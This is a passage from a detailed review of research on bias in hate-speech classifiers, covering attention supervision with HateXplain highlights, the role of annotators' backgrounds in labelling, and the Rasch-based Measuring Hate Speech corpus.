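Mehra and colleagues also changed which highlights counted. One version used only words that all the annotators had marked, and another used every word that any of them had marked. At a λ of 100, the subgroup score rose from 0.761 to 0.796 with the strict rule and to 0.794 with the loose one. At a λ of 1, the strict rule lowered the score from 0.788 to 0.777. The gains at a λ of 100 are more likely to come from variation between training runs than from better highlights, since it's hard to see why opposite changes would help equally.

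### Learning to predict the highlights

Kim and colleagues noticed a flaw in the original method. If annotators highlight nearly every word of a toxic post, the target weights become almost equal, just as they are for a normal post. Their method, masked rationale prediction, avoids this by giving each word a 1 or a 0. A word gets a 1 if more than half of the annotators who highlighted the post marked that word. Every word in a normal post gets a 0.

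Kim and colleagues train the model in two stages. In the first, the model gets all the words of a post but only half of the 1s and 0s that mark whether each word was highlighted, and it learns to predict the rest. For "Useless refugees arrived yesterday", it might get a 1 for "useless" and a 0 for "yesterday", and have to predict a 1 for "refugees" and a 0 for "arrived". For "My refugee neighbours fixed my bike", every word is a 0. In the second stage, they remove the 1s and 0s and train the model on the class labels, so the finished classifier needs no highlights to classify a new post.

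This method makes the contrast between harmless and toxic posts explicit, since a group's name can be marked 1 in an attack but is always marked 0 in a harmless post. Kim and colleagues also tested a version that hid all the 1s and 0s in the first stage. As a control, they gave another BERT model extra training on the same posts without highlights, hiding 15% of the words for the model to guess.

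| First stage of training | Accuracy | GMB subgroup | GMB BPSN | GMB BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| Predicting hidden words (control) | 0.700 | 0.790 | 0.677 | 0.809 |
| Predicting all highlights | 0.707 | 0.814 | 0.746 | 0.848 |
| Predicting half of the highlights | 0.704 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |

Much of the improvement doesn't require highlights. Training the control to guess hidden words raised the subgroup score by 0.028, just over half of the 0.053 gained with masked rationale prediction, and also produced just over half of the BNSP gain. But it lowered the BPSN score from 0.709 to 0.677, while the models that learned from highlights reached about 0.75. That difference of 0.071 is the best evidence that highlights can reduce false positives on harmless posts about a group.

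Predicting hidden words is an imperfect control. Only toxic posts contain 1s, so predicting highlights gives the model extra training in telling toxic posts from normal ones, which is what the bias tests measure, while predicting hidden words does not. A better control would label every word in a toxic post 1 and every word in a normal post 0. Muscato and colleagues trained models on "all words" in this way but didn't measure bias between groups.

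Kim and colleagues also took the scores for ordinary BERT from the original paper instead of training it themselves, and they report no repeated runs. Their results justify a larger test but don't establish how much the highlights contributed.

### Increasing the supervision step by step

The clearest test comes from Eilertsen and colleagues. In their method, Supervised Rational Attention, each word has a target rᵢ of 1 if at least half of the highlighters marked it and 0 otherwise. For toxic posts with highlights, they minimise:

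total loss = classification loss + α × [(a₁ − r₁)² + … + (a_L − r_L)²] / L

Here L is the number of words. For normal posts, they use only the classification loss. They supervise a single attention head in one of BERT's later layers. Supervising other heads or layers gave similar accuracy and a similar match with the highlights.

The attention loss can't reach zero when annotators marked several words, because the attention weights must add up to 1. If they marked five words in a 23-word post, the lowest possible loss is about 0.14, which the model reaches by giving each marked word a weight of 0.2. Spreading attention evenly over the whole post gives a loss of about 0.20. Multiplied by an α of 10, the difference is about 0.6. The strengths α and λ therefore aren't on the same scale.

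Eilertsen and colleagues trained the model with 11 values of α, including 0, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives results for five of the α values.

| α | IOU F1 | Token F1 | GMB subgroup | GMB BPSN | GMB BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no highlights) | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.7165 | 0.7170 | 0.8169 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.540 | 0.7143 | 0.7191 | 0.8212 |
| 0.5 | 0.477 | 0.605 | 0.7128 | 0.7192 | 0.8244 |
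| 10 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.7120 | 0.7211 | 0.8186 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.7157 | 0.7192 | 0.8204 |

The bias scores barely changed, even though the model's attention changed a lot. At an α of 10, the subgroup score had a standard deviation of 0.003 across seeds, so a gain as large as the 0.045 reported for the original method would have been obvious.

Eilertsen and colleagues mostly compare their model with scores from earlier papers instead of with the same model trained without highlights (α = 0). They therefore attribute to the highlights a benefit and a drawback that were both present without them. They present a BNSP score of 0.835 as a large improvement on the 0.763 of the original BERT trained on highlights, but their own model scored 0.817 without highlights. They also describe a lower subgroup score as a trade-off for better explanations, although it was just as low without highlights.

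Their paper reports two BNSP scores for an α of 10: 0.835 in the main results and 0.819 in this series. The difference of 0.016 is larger than any change in BNSP in the table.

The subgroup score without highlights, 0.7165, is also about 0.045 lower than the 0.762 that Mathew and colleagues reported for ordinary BERT. This gap between two BERT models trained without highlights is as large as the improvement that highlights supposedly gave the original model. Eilertsen and colleagues made their own split into training and test posts, which could explain some of the gap. The teams may also have trained BERT differently or combined its three class probabilities into a toxicity score in different ways. A difference of this size between two papers therefore can't be attributed to highlights.

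Two of Eilertsen and colleagues' examples show how attention can change without affecting a bias test. In one, the writer of a friendly post uses a reclaimed racial slur for a friend. The supervised model put 99% of its attention on the slur but still correctly classified the post as non-offensive. The other post compares refugees to rabid foxes and is labeled "hateful". Supervision raised the model's probability for "hateful" from 7% to 39%, but its combined probability for the two toxic classes rose only from 97% to 98%. The bias tests merge those classes, so the improvement would hardly change their results.

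This experiment doesn't rule out every form of rationale supervision. Eilertsen and colleagues supervised attention only in toxic posts. The original method also trains the model to spread its attention evenly across normal posts, and Kim and colleagues' method labels every word in those posts 0. If the benefit comes from this word-level supervision of normal posts, Supervised Rational Attention would not provide it.

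### A new design and hidden group names

In *Bi-Attention HateXplain*, a second recurrent network calculates the attention weights. The idea is that neighbouring words should often have similar weights, whereas the original network's weights vary erratically from word to word. The new model scored higher than the original recurrent network trained on highlights for subgroup AUC (0.734 vs 0.691), BPSN (0.724 vs 0.636) and BNSP (0.706 vs 0.674).

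Both of those models learned from highlights, so the improvement must come from something else, such as the new model's design or tuning. The paper doesn't include a version of the new model trained without highlights. The new model's subgroup score is still below the original 0.762 for BERT without highlights.

Mehra and colleagues tried a more direct approach, replacing group names in the training posts with a placeholder so that the model would have to learn from the other words.

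| λ | Group names in training | Accuracy | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visible | 0.686 | 0.788 | 0.705 | 0.799 |
| 1 | Hidden | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0.788 |
| 100 | Visible | 0.689 | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.792 |
| 100 | Hidden | 0.694 | 0.730 | 0.703 | 0.803 |

The paper concludes that hiding group names during training reduced bias, but five of the six bias scores fell, which indicates more bias. Elsewhere, the paper offers a plausible reason. A sentence about getting rid of Jews is hateful, while the same sentence about mosquitoes is harmless. A model trained without the names can't learn this difference and may come to treat "get rid of" as toxic everywhere. Hiding group names is a poor substitute for learning when they matter, because a classifier sometimes needs them to recognise an attack.

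### Spreading attention without highlights

If the problem is that a model concentrates on a few words, it may be enough to discourage concentration in general. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, do this without highlights or lists of group names. They measure how widely the model spreads its attention using entropy, −(a₁ ln a₁ + … + aₙ ln aₙ). Even attention over four words has an entropy of 1.39. A weight of 0.97 on one word and 0.01 on each of the others gives 0.17. Their method first smooths the weights, which makes this difference smaller, and then rewards high entropy in every layer:

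total loss = classification loss − α × (sum of the average entropies of all layers)

They tested the method on template sentences with different group names and compared it with an earlier method that reduces the influence of group names found in a prepared list. The scores below are ordinary averages over the names, not GMB scores.

| Training data | Method | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
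| English posts about women | Ordinary BERT | 0.710 | 0.666 |
| | List of names | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| | Incomplete list | 0.686 | 0.674 |
| | Entropy | 0.801 | 0.752 |
| English tweets about many groups | Ordinary BERT | 0.694 | 0.671 |
| | List of names | 0.562 | 0.556 |
| | Entropy | 0.743 | 0.713 |
| Italian posts about women | Ordinary BERT | 0.473 | 0.475 |
| | Translated list | 0.455 | 0.459 |
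| | Entropy | 0.486 | 0.487 |

On the English posts about women, the entropy method did about as well as the full list and much better than the list with some names missing. This is a practical advantage because nobody can list every name people use for a group. But in Italian, all the scores were slightly below chance, so the method didn't solve the problem there.

The result for the tweets about many groups is less convincing than it looks. 88% of the test tweets in that dataset are hateful, so labelling every tweet hateful would give an F1 score of 0.94. Ordinary BERT scored only 0.70, so the entropy method was compared with an unusually weak classifier. Attanasio and colleagues also report no significance tests for the AUC scores.

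This work suggests that any real benefit in the original HateXplain experiment may have come from how the model was trained on normal posts, rather than from the highlights. Mathew and colleagues trained the model to spread its attention evenly across those posts, which is similar to maximising entropy and requires no highlights. Mehra and colleagues' results count against this explanation, since their scores fell as the attention loss was given more weight. However, none of these studies applied the attention loss to normal posts alone, which would show whether that part is enough to produce the benefit.

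### Benefits that appear only on new data

Training on highlights might help more on posts from other sites and annotators, where patterns learned from HateXplain stop working. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) investigated the same question in *ER-TEST* for sentiment analysis and for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used the same basic formula as the HateXplain models, a classification loss plus a weighted loss for mismatches with human highlights.

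On familiar data, none of the 18 versions did significantly better than ordinary training, but many did better on new datasets. On the inference task, the best version raised F1 on a new dataset from 0.46 to 0.55. Some versions did worse than ordinary training. The best way to measure the mismatch depended on the task.

In the sentiment experiments, Joshi and colleagues also found that, on average, 30 minutes spent highlighting existing examples gave about the same performance on new datasets as 24 hours spent labelling more examples. They suspect that the new labels helped less at first because they came from different annotators. General lists of sentiment words sometimes worked as well as individual highlights, which would reduce the annotation work further.

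These results concern accuracy rather than bias. A classifier can become more accurate on new posts about every group and still have the same gaps between groups. But the results do show that an effect can appear on other data even when scores on familiar posts stay flat, as they did in Eilertsen and colleagues' series. Testing the models from that series on HateCheck's template sentences would be a simple way to look for such an effect.

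### Explanations from language models

BERT has only 110 million parameters, and newer systems use explanations in other ways. Eilertsen and colleagues describe SHIELD, in which GPT-3.5 picks out the reasons for a label and a smaller classifier uses them along with the post. They also describe HARE, which trains classifiers on step-by-step explanations written by a language model. One version, with explanations based on human annotations, reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for a model trained directly on the annotations. This small gain doesn't show whether the model treats groups more equally.

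A system called IFAN addresses bias more directly. People correct a classifier's explanations, and the system uses their corrections to update the model. BERT's precision on HateXplain posts about Jews rose from 0.95 to 0.97, but a small improvement for one group doesn't show that the gap between groups has narrowed.

### How strong the evidence is

The next table shows how each bias score changed when highlights were added or given more weight. Each row compares models from a single paper. In Kim and colleagues' row, the model without highlights is their hidden-word control.

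| Comparison | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues, recurrent network | +0.038 | −0.026 | +0.006 | None reported |
| Mathew and colleagues, BERT | +0.045 | +0.036 | +0.006 | None reported |
| Mehra and colleagues, λ from 0.001 to 100 | −0.053 | −0.051 | +0.002 | None reported |
| Kim and colleagues, half of the highlights | +0.025 | +0.071 | +0.045 | None reported |
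| Eilertsen and colleagues, α from 0 to 10 | −0.005 | +0.004 | +0.002 | Five |

The only comparison with repeated runs showed almost no effect. The others differ even in the direction of the change, except on BNSP, where most of the changes are tiny. Supervising attention has therefore not been shown to reduce bias on HateXplain. Predicting highlights looks more promising, mainly because of Kim and colleagues' BPSN result, but it needs to be tested against a better control.

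A convincing experiment would train the same model on the same split with real highlights, random words highlighted, all words highlighted and no highlights, using at least five seeds for each. If real highlights did no better than random ones, the annotators' choices could not explain any improvement. The researchers would also need to report each group's score separately and test on template sentences, where mistakes in HateXplain's labels can't affect the result.

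For a team that only wants to reduce false positives on group names, adding harmless text about those groups to the training data currently has better support than training on highlighted words. Dixon and colleagues tested the added text against the kind of control that most studies of highlighted-word training lack.

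## Annotators' backgrounds and the labels they give

The same pool of workers produced HateXplain's class labels and its highlights, so training on the highlights can't correct a judgement that most of the workers shared. Several experiments have tested whether such judgements depend on who the annotators are, what they believe and what they know about the writer.

### Tweets in African American English

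African American English is a variety of English common among Black Americans, although many don't use it and some of its users aren't Black. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether annotators mistake it for abuse. They had no information about the writers, so they used an existing language model to estimate, from each tweet's wording, the probability that it was in African American English. The model was built from about 60 million tweets with known locations and US census figures on race.

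This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the 24,783 tweets that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, and of 0.36 with the label "abusive" in the roughly 100,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues published in 2018. Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and compared each classifier's errors on the two dialects.

| Training and test data | Dialect | Accuracy | Harmless tweets marked offensive or abusive |
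|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 tweets | African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% |
| 2017 tweets | White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| 2018 tweets | African American English | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| 2018 tweets | White-aligned English | 82.7% | 4.5% |

On the 2017 tweets, the classifier was more accurate on African American English even though its false positive rate was five times as high. This can happen when annotators have labelled most of a dialect's tweets offensive, because a classifier that labels nearly all of them offensive will then usually match the annotators' labels. The false positive rates are also calculated from those labels, so the true rate for African American English could be higher.

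These correlations don't show that the annotators caused the problem. Davidson and colleagues selected the 2017 tweets with a list of hate words, some of which are everyday words in African American English. This selection could have produced a dataset with many tweets in this dialect that almost any annotator would call offensive.

### Telling annotators about the writer

To separate the annotators' judgement from the choice of tweets, Sap and colleagues had three sets of workers judge the same 1,351 tweets. The first set (110 workers) saw only the text, the second (143) also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the third (81) saw the text and the writer's likely race. Each tweet received five judgements from each set. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African American English, excluding "maybe" answers.

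| What workers saw | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information made workers less likely to think a tweet could offend anyone. Only the information about race had a significant effect on whether they found it offensive themselves.

However, besides identifying the dialect or race, the instructions told workers that certain words, including a reclaimed slur, are considered harmless when Black people use them. The examples for the race condition marked several such tweets as not toxic. Workers may have followed this rule, so the experiment can't show the effect of the dialect or race information alone. Sap and colleagues also mention that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

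Garg and colleagues warn that details about a writer can help annotators recognise harmless language but can also trigger their prejudices. In this experiment the average moved towards "not offensive", but three quarters of the workers were white and all had read the same advice about reclaimed words.

### Classifiers trained on five datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, looked for the same bias in five Twitter datasets with different kinds of annotators. Besides the 2017 and 2018 collections, they used one labelled by Waseem and Hovy themselves, one labelled for Waseem by feminist and anti-racism activists, and one labelled by Golbeck and colleagues. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each dataset and applied it to 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used "black-aligned" language and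 14.5 million by people who mostly used "white-aligned" language.

| Who labelled the training data | Predicted class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowdworkers (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

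These percentages are not error rates, because nobody had labelled the tweets in the comparison. The black-aligned set may have contained more abuse, although Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber expected it to contain less racism, since Black people are more often the targets.

Part of the difference comes from individual words. One vulgar word for women appeared in 1.7% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of the white-aligned ones. In both sets, the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's labels labeled about 95% of the tweets with this word as sexist. The word therefore accounts for about a third of that classifier's gap between the two sets.

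The researchers also compared black-aligned and white-aligned tweets that all contained the same reclaimed slur. The classifier trained on the 2017 data labeled 58% of the black-aligned tweets hate speech and 42% offensive, compared with 64% and 35% of the white-aligned ones. If the two classes were merged, as in HateXplain's bias tests, the classifier would flag more than 99% of the tweets in each group. The harm would still fall mainly on Black writers, because the slur was 15 times as common in the black-aligned tweets.

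Davidson and colleagues take the result for the activists' labels as a sign that activists may have biases similar to those of other annotators. The evidence is weak because the activists labelled tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected with their own list of keywords. The classifier could have learned its bias from the selection of tweets even if every label was fair.

### Beliefs and race

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured annotators' beliefs as well as their identities. In the first of two studies, 641 US crowdworkers rated the same 15 posts and then answered questions about their attitudes. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five expressed anti-Black prejudice. The table shows how the workers' attitudes correlated with their ratings of the five anti-Black posts.

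| Annotators' attitude | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech causes harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

Racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings share about 26% of their variation, which is the square of their correlation. Black workers rated these posts as slightly more offensive than white workers did (3.85 compared with 3.59 on a five-point scale). This difference of 0.30 standard deviations corresponds to only about 1% of the variation in ratings, given that 13% of the workers were Black.

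The figure for racist beliefs partly reflects an overlap between the questions and the posts. The questionnaire measured resentment towards racial minorities and denial of racial inequality, and one of the five posts read "Where is white history month?" People who share the resentment behind that post are unlikely to call it racist. Workers also answered the questionnaire after rating the posts, so some may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings.

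The correlations with beliefs were much weaker for the posts in African American English. The correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was only 0.09. Black and white workers' ratings of offensiveness did not differ significantly. But with about 83 Black workers, the 95% range for the difference of 0.14 standard deviations is roughly −0.09 to 0.37, so a moderate effect is still possible.

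In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, and the difference in ratings of racism was largest for posts with a reclaimed slur. The first study had found only a weak link between conservatism and ratings of racism for posts in African American English, and it was not statistically significant.

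Neither of Sap's papers showed that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The 2019 experiment tested the effect of what workers were told, not of their race, and the 2021 paper found no such difference between annotators. Researchers sometimes overstate these results. For example, *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites both papers as evidence that non-Black annotators are more likely to give these ratings.

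### Stereotypes about the group in a post

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) studied annotators' views of the groups that posts mention. They recruited 1,228 US adults and kept the 857 who passed checks on a definition of hate speech. Participants rated a typical member of each of eight groups for friendliness, helpfulness and violence, which measured perceived warmth, and for intelligence, which measured perceived competence. They then labelled seven Gab posts about each group.

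Each extra point that participants gave a group for competence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate labels for posts about that group, or about 23% more between the lowest and highest ratings. Higher competence ratings were also associated with less disagreement with other participants. Warmth ratings had no significant effect. Earlier annotators had disagreed on all 56 posts, so the effect of competence ratings may be smaller for clear cases.

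For their second study, Davani and colleagues used the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 trained research assistants had labelled 27,665 posts. They had no questionnaire for these assistants, so they estimated stereotypes from how closely each group's name was associated with words for warmth and competence in Wikipedia text. Like the participants in the first study, the assistants disagreed less about posts mentioning groups associated with competence. But they were less likely to label these posts hateful, which is the opposite of what the first study found. Davani and colleagues suggest that trained annotators don't see groups such as white people as typical targets of hate.

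In their third study, they trained BERT on the corpus 100 times with different splits. It made more false positives and false negatives on posts about groups with low scores for warmth or competence. (The captions of two charts give the opposite direction, but the text and the coefficients both give this one.) A one-point increase in the competence score was associated with 20% fewer false positives. If this is the same score as in the second study, where the highest value for any group was 0.22, a realistic increase of 0.1 would reduce false positives by only about 2%.

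The three studies don't establish that annotators' stereotypes cause a classifier's errors. The third measured stereotypes in Wikipedia text rather than in the annotators. Names with low scores may also appear more often in hateful training posts, which would produce false positives even if every label were correct, as Dixon and colleagues found for "gay".

### When group members relabel the comments

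Goyal and colleagues had three pools of US raters judge 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Each comment received five annotations from each pool, for a total of 382,500.

The table shows each group's odds of choosing a label divided by the control pool's odds. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A value above 1 in the table means the group was more likely than the control pool to choose the label.

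| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Most of these differences are small. If the control pool called 10% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ pool would call about 10.4% toxic. The significance tests may also overstate how certain the differences are. Each pool made 127,500 judgements, but each rater judged many comments, so a few unusually strict raters could shift a pool's average by this much.

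Small average differences between pools can hide larger disagreements, in both directions, on individual comments. The specialised pools differed from the control pool by at least one point on a four-point toxicity scale for about 12% of comments. About 71% of these comments mentioned one of the identities, compared with 49% of the comments to which the pools gave the same average rating.

Some of these disagreements are due to chance. If a comment divided people evenly between "Toxic" and "Not toxic", two pools of five from the same population would differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. Most comments are less divisive, so chance alone should produce a lower rate across the dataset. Goyal and colleagues published every rating, so researchers could estimate this effect by shuffling the raters between pools.

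The table uses five comments that mention gay people, taken from the paper's examples of strong disagreement, to show how the choice of rater pool affects a bias test. The last two columns give the share of raters in each pool who called each comment toxic.

| Comment | Perspective score | Control pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour | 0.74 | 0% | 100% |
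| Questions what a gay priest gives up | 0.44 | 0% | 80% |
| Mocks Christians who reject gay neighbours | 0.65 | 80% | 0% |
| Objects to blaming someone's behaviour on being gay | 0.77 | 80% | 0% |
| Expresses fear for gay relatives | 0.50 | 80% | 0% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, Perspective API marks every comment except the second as toxic. The measured error rates depend on whose majority supplies the labels:

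| Source of the labels | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control pool | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| LGBTQ pool | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

Goyal and colleagues chose these comments because the pools disagreed so strongly, so labels in a full dataset would change much less. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments about gay people, the control pool labels 900 as normal, and a classifier wrongly flags 90 of those, or 10%. If LGBTQ raters change 20 flagged comments from toxic to normal and 20 unflagged ones from normal to toxic, the false positive rate rises to 110 out of 900, or 12.2%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

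Goyal and colleagues also trained a BERT model on each pool's labels. On HateCheck's template sentences, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control model and 0.709 for the African American model. On the original Civil Comments test labels, the LGBTQ model did worst, with an AUC of 0.869 compared with 0.903 and 0.914 for the other two. The Civil Comments result can't show which model is better, because models score higher on that test when they agree with the general pool of raters who made the original labels. The paper reports only one model per pool, so some of the differences may come from variation between training runs.

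### What worker numbers can't show

HateXplain's public files give each worker an identifier, so researchers can follow one person's votes across the dataset. But the files contain no information about the workers' race, gender, religion, age or beliefs. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, lists 78 that don't report annotator demographics either, more than half of its sample. Only six report annotators' sexual orientation.

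Without this information, nobody can recalculate HateXplain's bias scores using only the votes of group members. Researchers also can't check whether the pilot removed workers from some groups more often than others. Nor can they check whether the remaining workers rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators would have, as non-Asian annotators did in the experiment by Suvarna and colleagues.

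Even with complete demographic data on its annotators, HateXplain would not have had enough votes from members of minority groups. Goyal and colleagues cite US population shares of 13.4% for African Americans and 4.5% for LGBTQ people. If HateXplain's workers had matched these shares, African Americans would have formed a majority on about 5% of its three-person panels, and LGBTQ people on about 0.6%. Dataset creators who want judgements from members of these groups have to recruit those members deliberately.

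### How much demographics explain

Recent evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analyses four datasets that include individual ratings and information about the annotators. Its statistical model gives each annotator a separate baseline for strictness. Without these baselines, 50 ratings from one strict older annotator would count as 50 separate pieces of evidence that older people are strict.

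In POPQUORN, a dataset with 262 annotators and 1,500 Reddit comments, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect on ratings by itself. An earlier analysis of the same data had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that its lack of baselines may explain the difference. Five of the seven clear effects came from features of the text, such as the number of hateful words. The other two came from combinations of factors. For example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

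The result was similar for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where 11 of the 15 clear effects came from the text and none came from an annotator characteristic alone. The method deliberately shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of demographics. Maurer and colleagues also found that the patterns varied considerably between datasets.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reaches a different conclusion by looking at posts that split annotators into opposing groups. Ethnicity helped explain the split in all but one of its datasets, particularly through the ratings of African American annotators. Gender was also a consistent factor.

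The two results are compatible. If Black annotators rate one post a point higher than everyone else and another a point lower, their average is the same as other people's, but annotators still differ by ethnicity on both posts. The disagreements that Goyal and colleagues found went in both directions. A statistical correction for strict raters would not remove such disagreements, because neither group is stricter overall. For bias tests, how group members differ from outsiders on posts about their own group therefore matters more than how strict they are on average.

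### Whose judgement should define the label

Goyal and colleagues argue that people from the affected group should judge posts about it, because they know the group's language and experience the abuse. Suvarna and colleagues go further and treat group members' labels as the gold standard for training and testing. Existing moderation tools matched these labels only 63.6% of the time on average. However, members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, so even a tool that reproduced the outsiders' labels perfectly would have matched only about 72.5% of the members' labels.

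Suvarna and colleagues asked all annotators whether a post would be toxic to the target group. Annotators outside the group had to guess how its members would react, while members could draw on their own experience. This is a good reason to prefer members' answers to that question, but not to every other question that people writing a moderation policy might ask.

Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should first decide what the labels are for. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, and the dataset preserves their differences. In prescriptive annotation, people apply a written rule, and disagreement is a sign that someone misapplied the rule or that it is unclear. A researcher studying attitudes needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

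They showed the difference using 60 annotators and 200 of the 2017 tweets. Each group of 20 labelled every tweet as hateful or not. The table gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

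Annotators given a short definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for their personal opinions. Dataset creators who provide only a sentence or two may think they are enforcing a definition when they are mostly collecting opinions. Röttger and colleagues consider such datasets undesirable because the labels neither represent a range of views nor apply one view consistently.

Detailed guidelines can still produce unfair labels. If a guideline said that a reclaimed slur is always hateful, annotators could agree almost perfectly and still wrongly label Black writers' text as hateful. The advantage of a written rule is that people can read it and object to it. Röttger and colleagues warn that those who write the rules may disregard minority views if marginalised people aren't involved.

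Relying on group members also has problems. Members disagree with one another, and some hold prejudices against their own group, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. When a post is about several groups, it is unclear whose judgement should count, since a joke that one group finds harmless could offend another. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative sample of opinion would need dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post.

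Researchers can combine the two approaches by having group members help write the guidelines and then asking a separate panel of members to judge a sample of posts without seeing those guidelines. They could then calculate a classifier's false positive rate against the guideline-based labels and against the panel's labels. If the rate were low against the first set but high against the second, the classifier would be applying the guidelines correctly, and the guidelines would need review.

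*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guideline they relied on for each post. Researchers could then trace false positives on posts about a group to a particular rule. HateXplain's highlights don't show which rule an annotator applied, because two annotators may mark the same slur even if one objects to any use of the word and the other only to its use as an insult.

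## The Measuring Hate Speech corpus and correction for strict raters

In HateXplain and the Civil Comments data, every annotator's vote counts equally, so a post's label depends partly on who judged it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to estimate how readily each annotator calls a comment hateful and to correct for it. For this corpus, 11,143 US workers on Mechanical Turk rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*).

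### Ten questions instead of one verdict

Raters described a comment's sentiment and marked any groups it was "directed at or about". They then answered eight questions about how the comment treated those groups: whether it was respectful, insulting or humiliating, whether it attacked or defended them, and whether it called them inferior, dehumanized them, or called for violence or mass killing. Finally, they said whether the comment was hate speech. Most questions had five possible answers.

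The tags therefore cover groups that a comment mentions as well as groups it targets. The 42 subgroups include Christians, Hindus, men, transgender people and people with disabilities, none of whom have their own score in the standard HateXplain bias test. The corpus also records the raters' race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, education, income, age and politics. More than 80% of the raters were white.

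In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) chose comments using two models trained on 4,000 pilot comments, one to estimate whether a comment mentioned a group and one to estimate how hateful it was. They sampled heavily from both the hateful and the supportive ends, but gave every comment some chance of selection. Because they didn't search for a list of hate words, harmless comments in this corpus don't need to contain a listed word, whereas those in HateXplain do. However, the team had selected the pilot comments with a dictionary of identity terms and Perspective API, so indirect references to groups may still be rare.

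### Separating the comment from the rater

The Rasch model comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The Berkeley team used a version that also accounts for the person doing the marking:

ln(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives answer k rather than the next milder answer, k − 1. On the right, θ is the comment's hatefulness, δ is the question's difficulty, α is the rater's severity and τₖ is the threshold for that step, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree". All four are on the same scale, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

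A question is difficult if few comments score highly on it. Kennedy and colleagues estimated difficulties ranging from −2.62 for negative sentiment to 3.11 for calls for mass killing.

The word "severity" can mislead, because most people would call a rater with high severity lenient. A severe examiner gives low marks, and here a low mark means less hatefulness, so a rater with high severity is slow to call a comment hateful. A strict rater, who is quick to do so, has low severity.

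Suppose a strict rater (severity −1.2) and a lenient rater (severity 1.2) read the same comment. They answer five of the questions with yes or no, which makes the threshold 0. The strict rater says yes to three and the lenient rater to one. The table uses Kennedy and colleagues' difficulties to show how likely each rater would be to say yes if the comment's hatefulness were 0.6.

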